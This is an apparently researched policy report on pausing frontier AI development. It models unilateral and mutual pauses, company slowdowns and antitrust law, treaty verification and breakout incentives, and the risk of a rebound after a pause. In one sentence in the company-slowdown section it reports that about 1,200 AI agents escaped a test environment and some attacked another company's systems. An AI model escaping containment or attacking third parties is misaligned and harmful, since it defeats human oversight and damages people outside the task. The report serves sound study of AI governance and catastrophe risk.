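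| Compute floor, 0.85% to capability research | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would cut its risk from 75% to 65% and the lag would cut it to 68%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80% to 97% and the lag raises it to 87%. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway up Gan's capability scale and only three more to reach the top, and three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. Ceilings and lags raise global risk because they prolong this final period, which lets the follower nearly catch up. The world then has two sets of highly dangerous systems for longer.

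A compute floor slows the leader throughout, so more of the delay comes while its systems are still weak. It also builds up safety knowledge before the dangerous part begins, and much of the benefit comes from this extra safety work. When Gan kept safety research at its usual 5% and chose the best fixed share for capability research, global risk was 57% rather than 41%. Slowing further, by cutting capability research to 0.85%, makes the leader's own systems much safer but gives the follower so long to advance that global risk rises to 67%.

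These figures assume that danger from both countries ends when either reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. In the last column, the follower remains dangerous until it also reaches the top. The risk ceiling then leaves global risk at 99%, the same as racing, and the model lag slightly reduces global risk. So the finding that some safety rules make the world more dangerous holds only if the winner can stop the loser's systems from causing a catastrophe. The slower compute floor, which looked poor under the first assumption, becomes the best policy in the table.

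Pausing with safety research beats racing in both versions, but its advantage falls from 51 percentage points to five. The advantage would be larger if the follower were more careful. If the danger continues, a follower that learned about safety as fast as a full-speed leader would cut the risk after a 12-month pause from 94% to 62%. A follower that kept its slower program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress would cut it to 47%. A country pausing alone therefore has good reason to share its safety research while guarding its other discoveries, to the extent that it can separate them.

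Gan also tried a slower scenario in which the leader takes 36 months to finish at full speed. A pause of almost 12 months, started at the best moment, leaves a 49% risk, compared with 87% for racing. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes and that the leader knows when to start the pause.

On these numbers, a pause that the follower refuses to join can still be safer than no pause, provided that it ends before the follower catches up and the leader uses the time for safety work. A treaty that bound the leader for longer, with no right to leave if a rival refused to join, would be much harder to defend.

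### What if one company stops?

A company can pause for far less time than a country before losing its lead, because its nearest rivals often have similar chips and are only a month or two behind. If the follower has the same research capacity as the leader and there is no diffusion, Gan's formula implies that a company two months ahead would lose its lead after pausing for about 1.8 months. Its customers could also switch to a rival immediately.

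Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it called for a coordinated pause. According to Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026), the company wrote that one company stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause. This argument also excuses Anthropic from stopping first. A company that pauses alone does at least stop adding dangerous systems of its own, and it can fix a known fault before continuing. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked another company's systems.

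A joint slowdown by the top few companies would change more. None of them would lose customers to the others, and followers would have fewer new models and ideas to copy. ChinaTalk adds that the revenue American companies gave up would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. But any well-funded company that stayed out could take the lead, and Meta could be one. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the September 2026 call for a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that he argued companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

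### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat an agreement that only fixes prices or limits output as illegal whatever its purpose. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Because a joint slowdown looks like a limit on output, it is much harder to defend than an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule.

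Amodei divided his proposals along similar lines. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but he acknowledged that some ways of coordinating limits on progress are "legally challenging" and need government support. Within a week, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim the companies formed an illegal agreement when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding by itself to slow down, which is the kind of slowdown that accomplishes least.

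Lawyers disagree about whether the companies have a case. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, as Clubic reports. In his view, the law protects restrictions that serve a larger legitimate purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their position by talking about slowing down at all, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and let later releases follow from those. European regulators have punished rivals for agreeing not to improve a product, fining carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required.

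American officials have offered to talk with AI companies but have not offered them an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their broader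 guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in 2026.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision, doubted that courts could consider safety as a reason to allow less competition. Another preferred regulation to any private arrangement. A law that slowed every American developer would not require an agreement among competitors, and it would bind companies that had refused to join one. It would still leave foreign developers free to continue.

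## How long could a mutual pause hold before cheating paid?

If the United States and China both paused, neither would lose ground unless one attempted a secret breakout. Whether a breakout is worth attempting depends on how likely the other side is to discover it in time to respond. Gan modeled how this changes during a pause and found that an agreement both countries would willingly keep in its first year could stop being worth keeping in its second, even if nobody had cheated.

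### What three proposals would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it soon. The treaty would limit the computation anyone may use to train a model. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Three Berkeley professors proposed a "hardwired pause" in Mint in 2026, which would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved ones.

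| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Operations in each training run, and all but the smallest groups of AI chips | Nearly all AI chips, and the training runs on them | Chips that can train frontier models, and the output of chip factories |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese teams, with a joint technical body | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centers | Not specified |
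| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Each side can reach the other's newest computers | No set penalty, but the cheater loses the benefits of future cooperation |

The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above a hundredth of that limit need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

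Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If its explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for an inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. But inspections and sanctions both require a consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto measures against itself. In a serious dispute between the two, the accuser's only remaining option could be a last-resort provision that lets a member with credible evidence of a breach act alone.

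All three proposals need inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, but most of the more technical methods needed years of research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could walk around freely and read internal messages and work logs.

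Plan A is more demanding. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says the plan calls for declaring about 99% of the world's AI computing power and relies on verification systems that don't yet exist. Plan A's developers say in *Additional research for Plan A* that they are still substantially uncertain about their analysis of secret projects.

### The game behind an agreement

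Gan's game takes place at one review date during a pause. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each side pays for the monitoring in advance, then chooses whether to keep pausing or advance in secret, without knowing the other's choice. Monitoring may reveal a secret advance in time for the honest side to restart its own program, in which case the two sides are in an ordinary race.

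The table gives one country's payoffs before it pays for monitoring.

| Result | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other side does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It pauses and does not respond in time to the other side's advance | 20% | 0.6 |

In Gan's illustrative example, survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each has a 90% chance of keeping 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its share of control), so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

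Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together rather than racing, so neither would spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get from a mutual pause, but it gets only 1.0 if its rival responds in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance that the rival discovers it in time reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

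The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable here because an honest country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a continuing secret program. The amount needed to deter cheating is 0.383 divided by the response window in months, since inspectors with less time have to find things faster. Each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. A voluntary agreement is possible only if

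0.383 ÷ response window ≤ 0.056.

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either side gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 6.89 months.

Just enough monitoring to deter a calculating rival is a low standard of safety, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if the two countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, they would have only a 49% chance of discovering a breakout in time.

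### Why time runs against a pause

In Gan's model, a follower that began secret work at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. The modeled pause stops capability research but lets both countries keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it catches up faster and leaves the leader less time to respond.

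| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What cooperation is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but by month 24 both countries would prefer an open race, which is worth 1.0, to paying for the inspections.

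The leader's visible lead stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the lead would not notice that a secret program could catch up faster as the pause went on. A system able to expose any breach within ten months would be fast enough at first but too slow at month 12, because a secret program started then could catch up in less than nine months.

One remedy is to make the pause short, because near the end a secret program doesn't have time to catch up before everyone resumes. With these numbers, a pause of about 26 months would have no unprotected period, since only about seven months would remain at month 18.9. Gan's example uses a 36-month pause, which leaves a dangerous unprotected period.

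The date also depends on the terms of the agreement and on how similar the countries are.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
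| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on diffusion (61% of its initial progress rather than 81%) | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement still holds at month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. Cheaper monitoring therefore protects the whole pause.

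Matched safety research, which inspectors would verify along with the pause, makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month mutual pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. As an illustration, Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game, which lowers it to 6.8%. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more to spend on preventing it. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

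Each month a country takes to restart its program shortens the life of the agreement by about four months, so governments would have to decide in advance how to respond to a breach. That gives some reason for the MIRI draft's tight deadlines.

Agreements between near equals are the hardest to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even then, but only briefly. China's shortage of chips therefore makes a pause easier to enforce, though critics of a pause often cite it as a reason for America to keep going.

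### What if the race is more dangerous, or less?

A greater risk of catastrophe can make a pause harder to sustain, because it undermines the threat to start racing if another country cheats. In the game, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in Gan's main scenario for AI development the risk is 80%. At 80%, an honest country that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, so a cheater would have nothing to fear from discovery.

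Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. After about six months, the threat to restart the race if the other country cheats becomes believable, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. The two countries would have to get through the first six months without an effective deterrent.

If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less. The countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, so they would hardly have an agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 5.3.

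Another uncertainty is what a cheater has to achieve. Gan assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. But if the winner is whoever first builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower loses in the main example even if it cheats for all 36 months and the leader never responds. The leader resumes on schedule and builds that AI first, at month 39.6. If overtaking a rival for a few months brings no lasting advantage, a secret breach is much less tempting and the pause could last longer.

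The leader can cheat too. Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out. If that window also shrinks as the leader adds chips, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the latest point at which the pause could still hold falls to month 12.4.

### Could a pause last five years?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. By the same equations, halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation possible until about month 37 of that pause. Keeping it possible for all 60 months would require monitoring at about one-sixth of the assumed cost.

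The comparison is rough, because computing power that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Plan A also starts its pause later, when AI would be better at helping a secret program with its research. But it leaves six years to improve verification between the agreement and the pause.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues for planning a restart because it predicts that a complete and permanent pause would fall apart within years or decades. It also warns that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. Gan's results support that view if computing power keeps growing.

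But a treaty could stop that growth. According to Gan's equation, if the follower's computing power stayed at its initial level, a secret program would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it started. The hardwired pause would go further by retiring existing training chips and replacing them with chips that can only run models. Its supporters think it could last a decade or more, but that would depend on a thorough count of existing chips and strict monitoring of the factories.

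The supply chain makes this more plausible. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company for its mirrors.

But better algorithms could keep making cheating easier after chip production stops. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. In Gan's example, computing power grows by a factor of four each year, so a treaty that froze chips but not research might solve only part of the problem. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Its inspectors would have to interview researchers and keep track of where they work, which is more intrusive than counting chips and probably less reliable.

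Another way to extend a pause is to make the response harsher. In Gan's game, a cheater whose rival responds in time still gets 1.0, the same as if it had never joined. If it got nothing instead, perhaps because the rival disabled its data centers, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 22%, and cooperation would be possible until about month 31. Plan A might achieve something like this by keeping each side's newest computers within the other's reach. The military strikes that the MIRI draft allows are a less convincing threat between two nuclear powers.

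### Inspecting chips or locking them

A treaty could require chips that block forbidden work, rather than rely on inspectors to catch violations. In *Part III* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips with an attached secure processor that could either report what the chip does or enforce rules on it. They argue that an agreement based on inspection can be more stable than one that relies on chips to enforce the rules.

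They compare keeping an agreement with breaking it first. Keeping it is worth 1, and both losing the ensuing race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. A country gains by cheating if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1.

If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. When inspectors catch violations quickly, the other side can resume development at once, which should keep the cheater's chance of winning closer to 50%. At 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.68.

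Enforcing a pause through locks on chips would make cheating harder, but it would also leave the honest side less able to respond. A country that found a way around the locks could advance while its rival's chips were still restricted. The cheater's chance of winning might then be well above 74%, and fear of that outcome could stop governments from signing.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile, and a short head start might provide that chance. Aarne and Petrie concede that inspection leaves both countries with many unrestricted chips, which could make the pause's collapse sudden and dangerous. They add that fear of such a collapse might discourage cheating.

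The argument assumes that cheating is discovered quickly and that the honest side can catch up. Gan's model suggests that both become harder to ensure as computing power grows. An agreement based on inspection could therefore start out more stable than one based on locks but lose that advantage later.

The hardwired pause has some of the weakness of locks, because a country that had retired its training chips couldn't quickly restart development in response to a breach. A cheater would also have trouble finding enough training chips, so both the breakout and the response would be slower. Whether that is safer depends on how confident each country is that the other has given up its chips. The Berkeley professors would keep some training chips at internationally governed research sites, which might also give honest members a way to restart.

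### What inspectors learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors with enough access to rule out cheating may also learn things that help their own government compete or prepare an attack.

AI makes this problem worse in some ways. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, Chinese inspectors would read the work logs of American companies, which probably contain many of the ideas that keep those companies ahead. China could use them in a secret program, or in an open race if the agreement collapsed. To limit the damage, the MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data from training facilities and allows gentler monitoring of sensitive sites, such as military data centers. But it also gives the American and Chinese governments everything its technical body learns.

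Gan's cost of monitoring includes the resources used but not the harm a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. In the main example, no agreement is possible from the start if that harm adds more than about 74% to the assumed cost. Verification methods that reveal only whether a country has complied could therefore matter as much as cheaper inspections, but Scher and Thiergart expected such methods to take years to develop.

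Friedman objects more broadly that no system removes the need for trust, because countries still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give that country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

### Would the country in second place join?

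In October 2026, the law professor Peter Salib raised the problem that a state may refuse to join a pause that keeps it in second place. This problem largely doesn't arise in Gan's game, where each country's share of strategic control under a pause is, by assumption, the same as the share it would expect from a race.

A small change to that assumption can prevent an agreement. Suppose the follower expects half of the control if both race but less if both pause, because the pause preserves the leader's advantage. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the agreement fails from the first day if the follower's share under the pause is below about 43%. The follower still prefers a mutual pause to a race, but it gains less from the pause, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for the extra monitoring that would prevent cheating.

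Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to be more reluctant to sign than the follower. In their example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning values the race at 1.08, so it would reject an agreement worth 1. It would accept if the race carried more than a 17% risk of catastrophe. A follower with a 20% chance values the race at 0.27, so it should be eager to sign and might offer the leader concessions.

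The two arguments differ over what the follower gets from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume a very equal agreement, but one that froze the current ranking might not be equal. A Chinese government that thought it was about to catch up, or saw the pause as an attempt to preserve American dominance, could value the agreement much less than Aarne and Petrie assume.

The obvious thing for the leader to offer in return is more AI chips, but those would help a secret program catch up faster. Chips that can only run existing models would be safer, because they would give China more of the economic benefits of AI without adding much to its ability to train new systems. This is a practical advantage of the hardwired pause.

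### What a secret breach costs the honest side

In Gan's game, an honest country gets 1.0 if it responds to a breach in time, the same as if both countries had raced openly, and 0.6 if it doesn't. In both cases, monitoring also reduces its payoff, by 0.86 at the start of the pause. A country that keeps its word therefore does worse if its rival cheats than if nobody had attempted a treaty, even when inspectors catch the breach in time for it to respond.

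At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth 1.64 after the cost of monitoring, being cheated is worth about −0.13 on average, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that intends to comply should therefore join if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to comply too. By month 18, more expensive monitoring raises that threshold to about 98%.

When the other side cheats, the honest side mainly loses power rather than safety. In the game, the assumed risk of catastrophe is 20% when one country advances alone and 40% when both race. A secret breach would therefore be less dangerous for the rest of the world than open racing, unless the hidden project took far fewer precautions than an open one.

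A government that cared much more about survival than control might rather be cheated than race. It would then have no reason to resume racing after discovering a breach, so its rival would have no reason to fear discovery. In Gan's game, the threat to resume racing can protect a pause only if an unanswered breach would leave the honest side worse off than an open race.

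## If a pause ended early, would AI development rebound dangerously?

A pause can also end early without anyone cheating. Everyone can then resume at once, with more chips and perhaps better ideas than when they stopped. Critics fear that this overhang would make AI advance so fast that the world would be in more danger than if nobody had paused. Whether they are right depends mainly on when the pause starts, what safety researchers learn during it, and whether developing AI twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous.

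### What builds up during a pause

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry about a rebound with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on improving AI, which governments then lift completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so as soon as it ends, developers can train systems with far more computing power than before.

At Gan's assumed growth rate, developers would have four times as much after a one-year pause and 64 times as much after a three-year pause.

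Researchers could also build up ideas during a pause by devising better training methods on paper or with small models. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that such methods cut the computation a model needs by two-thirds each year. If that rate continued through a one-year pause, developers would resume with the equivalent of 12 times as much computing power. That figure is probably too high, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, which a pause would prohibit.

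The first models after a pause could then be a bigger jump from their predecessors than usual. If a company normally doubles the computing power behind each new model, it could quadruple it after a year's pause, and nobody would have studied the model in between. The AI Impacts essay adds that safety researchers would have less time to work with each of the best models, and society would have less time to get used to them.

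How much of this happens depends on what the pause restricts.

| Type of pause | Do chips build up? | Do ideas build up? | Could new models skip steps afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's draft, which also restricts research | Yes, at monitored sites | More slowly | Yes, if the limits vanish suddenly |
| Hardwired pause, which stops production of training chips | Only chips that run approved models | Yes, unless it also restricts research | Less easily |
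| Any pause with a gradual restart | Depends on the pause | Depends on the pause | Not while members obey the restart rules |

### Danger from having AI and danger from building it

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates whether a rebound would raise the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. As in Gan's other models, the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

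State hazard is the danger posed by a model that already exists, and it accumulates as long as the model is in use. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a risk that accumulates over time. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model, it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A pause stops step hazard for a while, but state hazard continues.

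Safety knowledge lowers both. The danger in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Adding about 0.69 to safety knowledge halves the danger. If the monthly dangers add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.386, which gives the 75%.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Suppose safety research achieves nothing during or after the pause. The pause then adds exposure while everyone waits, equal to its length times the state hazard of the best existing model. But it reduces exposure after development resumes, because the lab has more chips and spends less time at each later level of capability. Step hazard doesn't change, since the lab still has to go through the same levels.

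After a 12-month pause, computing power has quadrupled. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the lab resumes at twice its old speed. If it paused at the start, it gets through the whole period in 11.2 months instead of 18. The rebound therefore recovers 6.8 of the 12 months lost, and the lab finishes 5.2 months later than it would have without a pause.

The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows what happens when a 12-month pause starts at different times.

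| Pause starts in month | Capability reached, from 0 to 1 | Exposure while waiting | Exposure saved after resuming | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | – | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 12.8 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

A pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8, even though nobody learns anything, and raises the risk if it starts later. In an early pause, the lab waits with a fairly harmless model and afterwards hurries past the dangerous ones. If the pause started in month 15, the lab would wait a year with a model about 22 times as dangerous per month as the first one, while hurrying afterwards would reduce the risk by almost the same amount as it would after an early pause.

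At the cut-off, month 12.8 of 18, capability is only a third of the way up the scale, because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. If full-speed development took 36 months, the cut-off would be month 30. The cut-off doesn't depend on the 75% figure. If AI were a tenth as dangerous at every level, the exposure added and the exposure saved would both shrink to a tenth and would still be equal at month 12.8. But if early models were as dangerous to have around as later ones, a pause without learning would raise the risk whenever it started.

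The pause reduces exposure to danger only because of the overhang. If the number of chips stayed the same during the pause, the lab would resume at its old speed, and the pause would only add exposure. Critics of pausing expect the overhang to have the opposite effect. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger stops once the lab reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the strongest systems stayed dangerous, hurrying toward them would reduce exposure much less.

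### What safety research adds

Safety research can change the result far more than extra chips do. In Gan's main scenario, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. A 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research and no growth in chips, would then cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The size of this drop is an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict risk limits could bring the risk down to about 40%.

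If the lab also moved the chips it had used for capability research into safety research, it would learn 2.16 times as fast. After a pause near the start, the risk would then be about 20% with a full-speed rebound, or 15% if the lab resumed at its old pace. The rebound adds about five percentage points because safety research takes time, and a faster restart leaves less time between one level of capability and the next. Critics are right about this added risk, but in this scenario it is small compared with the 55-point reduction from the pause.

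That reduction depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a well-timed pause would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 55. Some critics doubt that researchers can learn much about strong models by studying weak ones. Gan tested a version in which half of all safety knowledge becomes useless over the period, while research on the strongest models is three times as productive as research on the first models. The best time to pause then moves from the start to month 9.2. If the lab resumes at its old pace, pausing at the start still cuts the risk to 30%, compared with 27% at month 9.2.

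Learning also makes later pauses worthwhile. If the lab resumes at its old pace, a pause with ordinary safety research lowers the risk as long as it starts before month 15.9. Moving research chips into safety work moves that cutoff to month 16.7. After that, the existing model is so dangerous, and so little development remains to be made safer, that no realistic amount of learning offsets the risk of waiting.

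Gan's formula gives a 57% risk if a one-year pause at the start, with ordinary safety research and no growth in chips, ends after six months. The risk would be 40% after the full year and 75% with no pause. Cutting a helpful pause short never makes it harmful as long as safety knowledge keeps its value and the lab resumes at its old pace. But if that knowledge loses value as models improve, a pause can add risk at first and reduce it only later, so ending it early could make a useful pause harmful.

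Gan does not consider a race after the treaty collapses. Gan analyzes a single lab that follows the rules and treats its rival only as a limit on how long that lab can delay. After a failed treaty, rivals might put all their new chips into capability research and cut the ordinary safety work that Gan assumes will continue.

### Is twice the speed more than twice as dangerous?

In the calculation without learning, building AI twice as fast doubles the monthly danger from building it but halves the time the work takes, so the total danger stays the same. Critics of pausing assume instead that a burst of progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time.

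Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out what difference this makes. (Leopold Aschenbrenner is the same person who argues for racing China to superintelligence.) They let the danger from development rise with speed raised to some power *ζ*. The total danger of covering a given stretch of progress is then proportional to

speed^(*ζ* − 1).

When *ζ* is 1, as Gan assumes for step hazard, speed does not change the total danger. When *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger and halves the number of months, so the total doubles. When *ζ* is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by about 30%.

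Gan acknowledges that a faster rebound could add risk if *ζ* were above 1, but doesn't calculate how much. The next table shows the results of putting *ζ* = 2 into Gan's formulas while keeping the risk at full speed at 75%. The calculations assume that every pause begins at the start of the period and that nobody learns anything.

| Length of pause | Months from restart to finish | Risk if *ζ* = 1 | Risk if *ζ* = 2 | Risk if the number of chips stands still |
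|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 14.4 | 73% | 76% | 75% |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 70% | 78% | 76% |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 65% | 85% | 76% |
| 36 months | 3.6 | 62% | 95% | 77% |

With *ζ* = 2, every one of these pauses raises the risk, and a three-year pause in which nobody learned anything would be disastrous. A 12-month pause goes from helpful to harmful when *ζ* rises above about 1.6. At that value, doubling the speed slightly more than triples the monthly danger from building.

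The longest pause is the most dangerous when *ζ* = 2. If a pause collapses early, fewer chips have accumulated, so the rebound is milder. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a long pause that yields little knowledge than to one that ends too soon.

Safety research again makes a large difference. If the lab switches its research chips to safety work during a 12-month pause at the start, and that work is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk after a full-speed rebound is about 20% when *ζ* = 1 and 24% when *ζ* = 2. Whether to fear the rebound therefore depends largely on whether one expects a year of safety research to work.

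Nobody knows the value of *ζ* for AI. It could be above 1 if each model needs separate testing by a limited number of skilled people, who would have less time for each model as the pace increased. It could be lower if the same precautions cover several models at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example from biology. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against two risky experiments as well as against one, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Frontier AI seems more like the laboratory case, since companies test their models one at a time and have cut testing when rushed. That is a reason to suspect that *ζ* is above 1, though it doesn't show that *ζ* is as high as 1.6.

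### Is slowing down dangerous in itself?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make a broader case against slowing technology. They argue that the world already contains dangerous technologies, so the longer it stays at its present level of technology, the more chances there are for a disaster. Faster progress shortens that exposure. It also makes societies richer, and therefore willing to give up more consumption for safety. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest speed of progress is typically above zero and could easily be high.

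The newer version includes the case that matters for a rebound, in which danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then raises the risk from new technology, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The safest speed in this case is finite, but above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. 2PM, a business newsletter, nevertheless concludes that a pause "merely increases exposure time". That would be true if nobody learned anything during the pause and chips did not improve.

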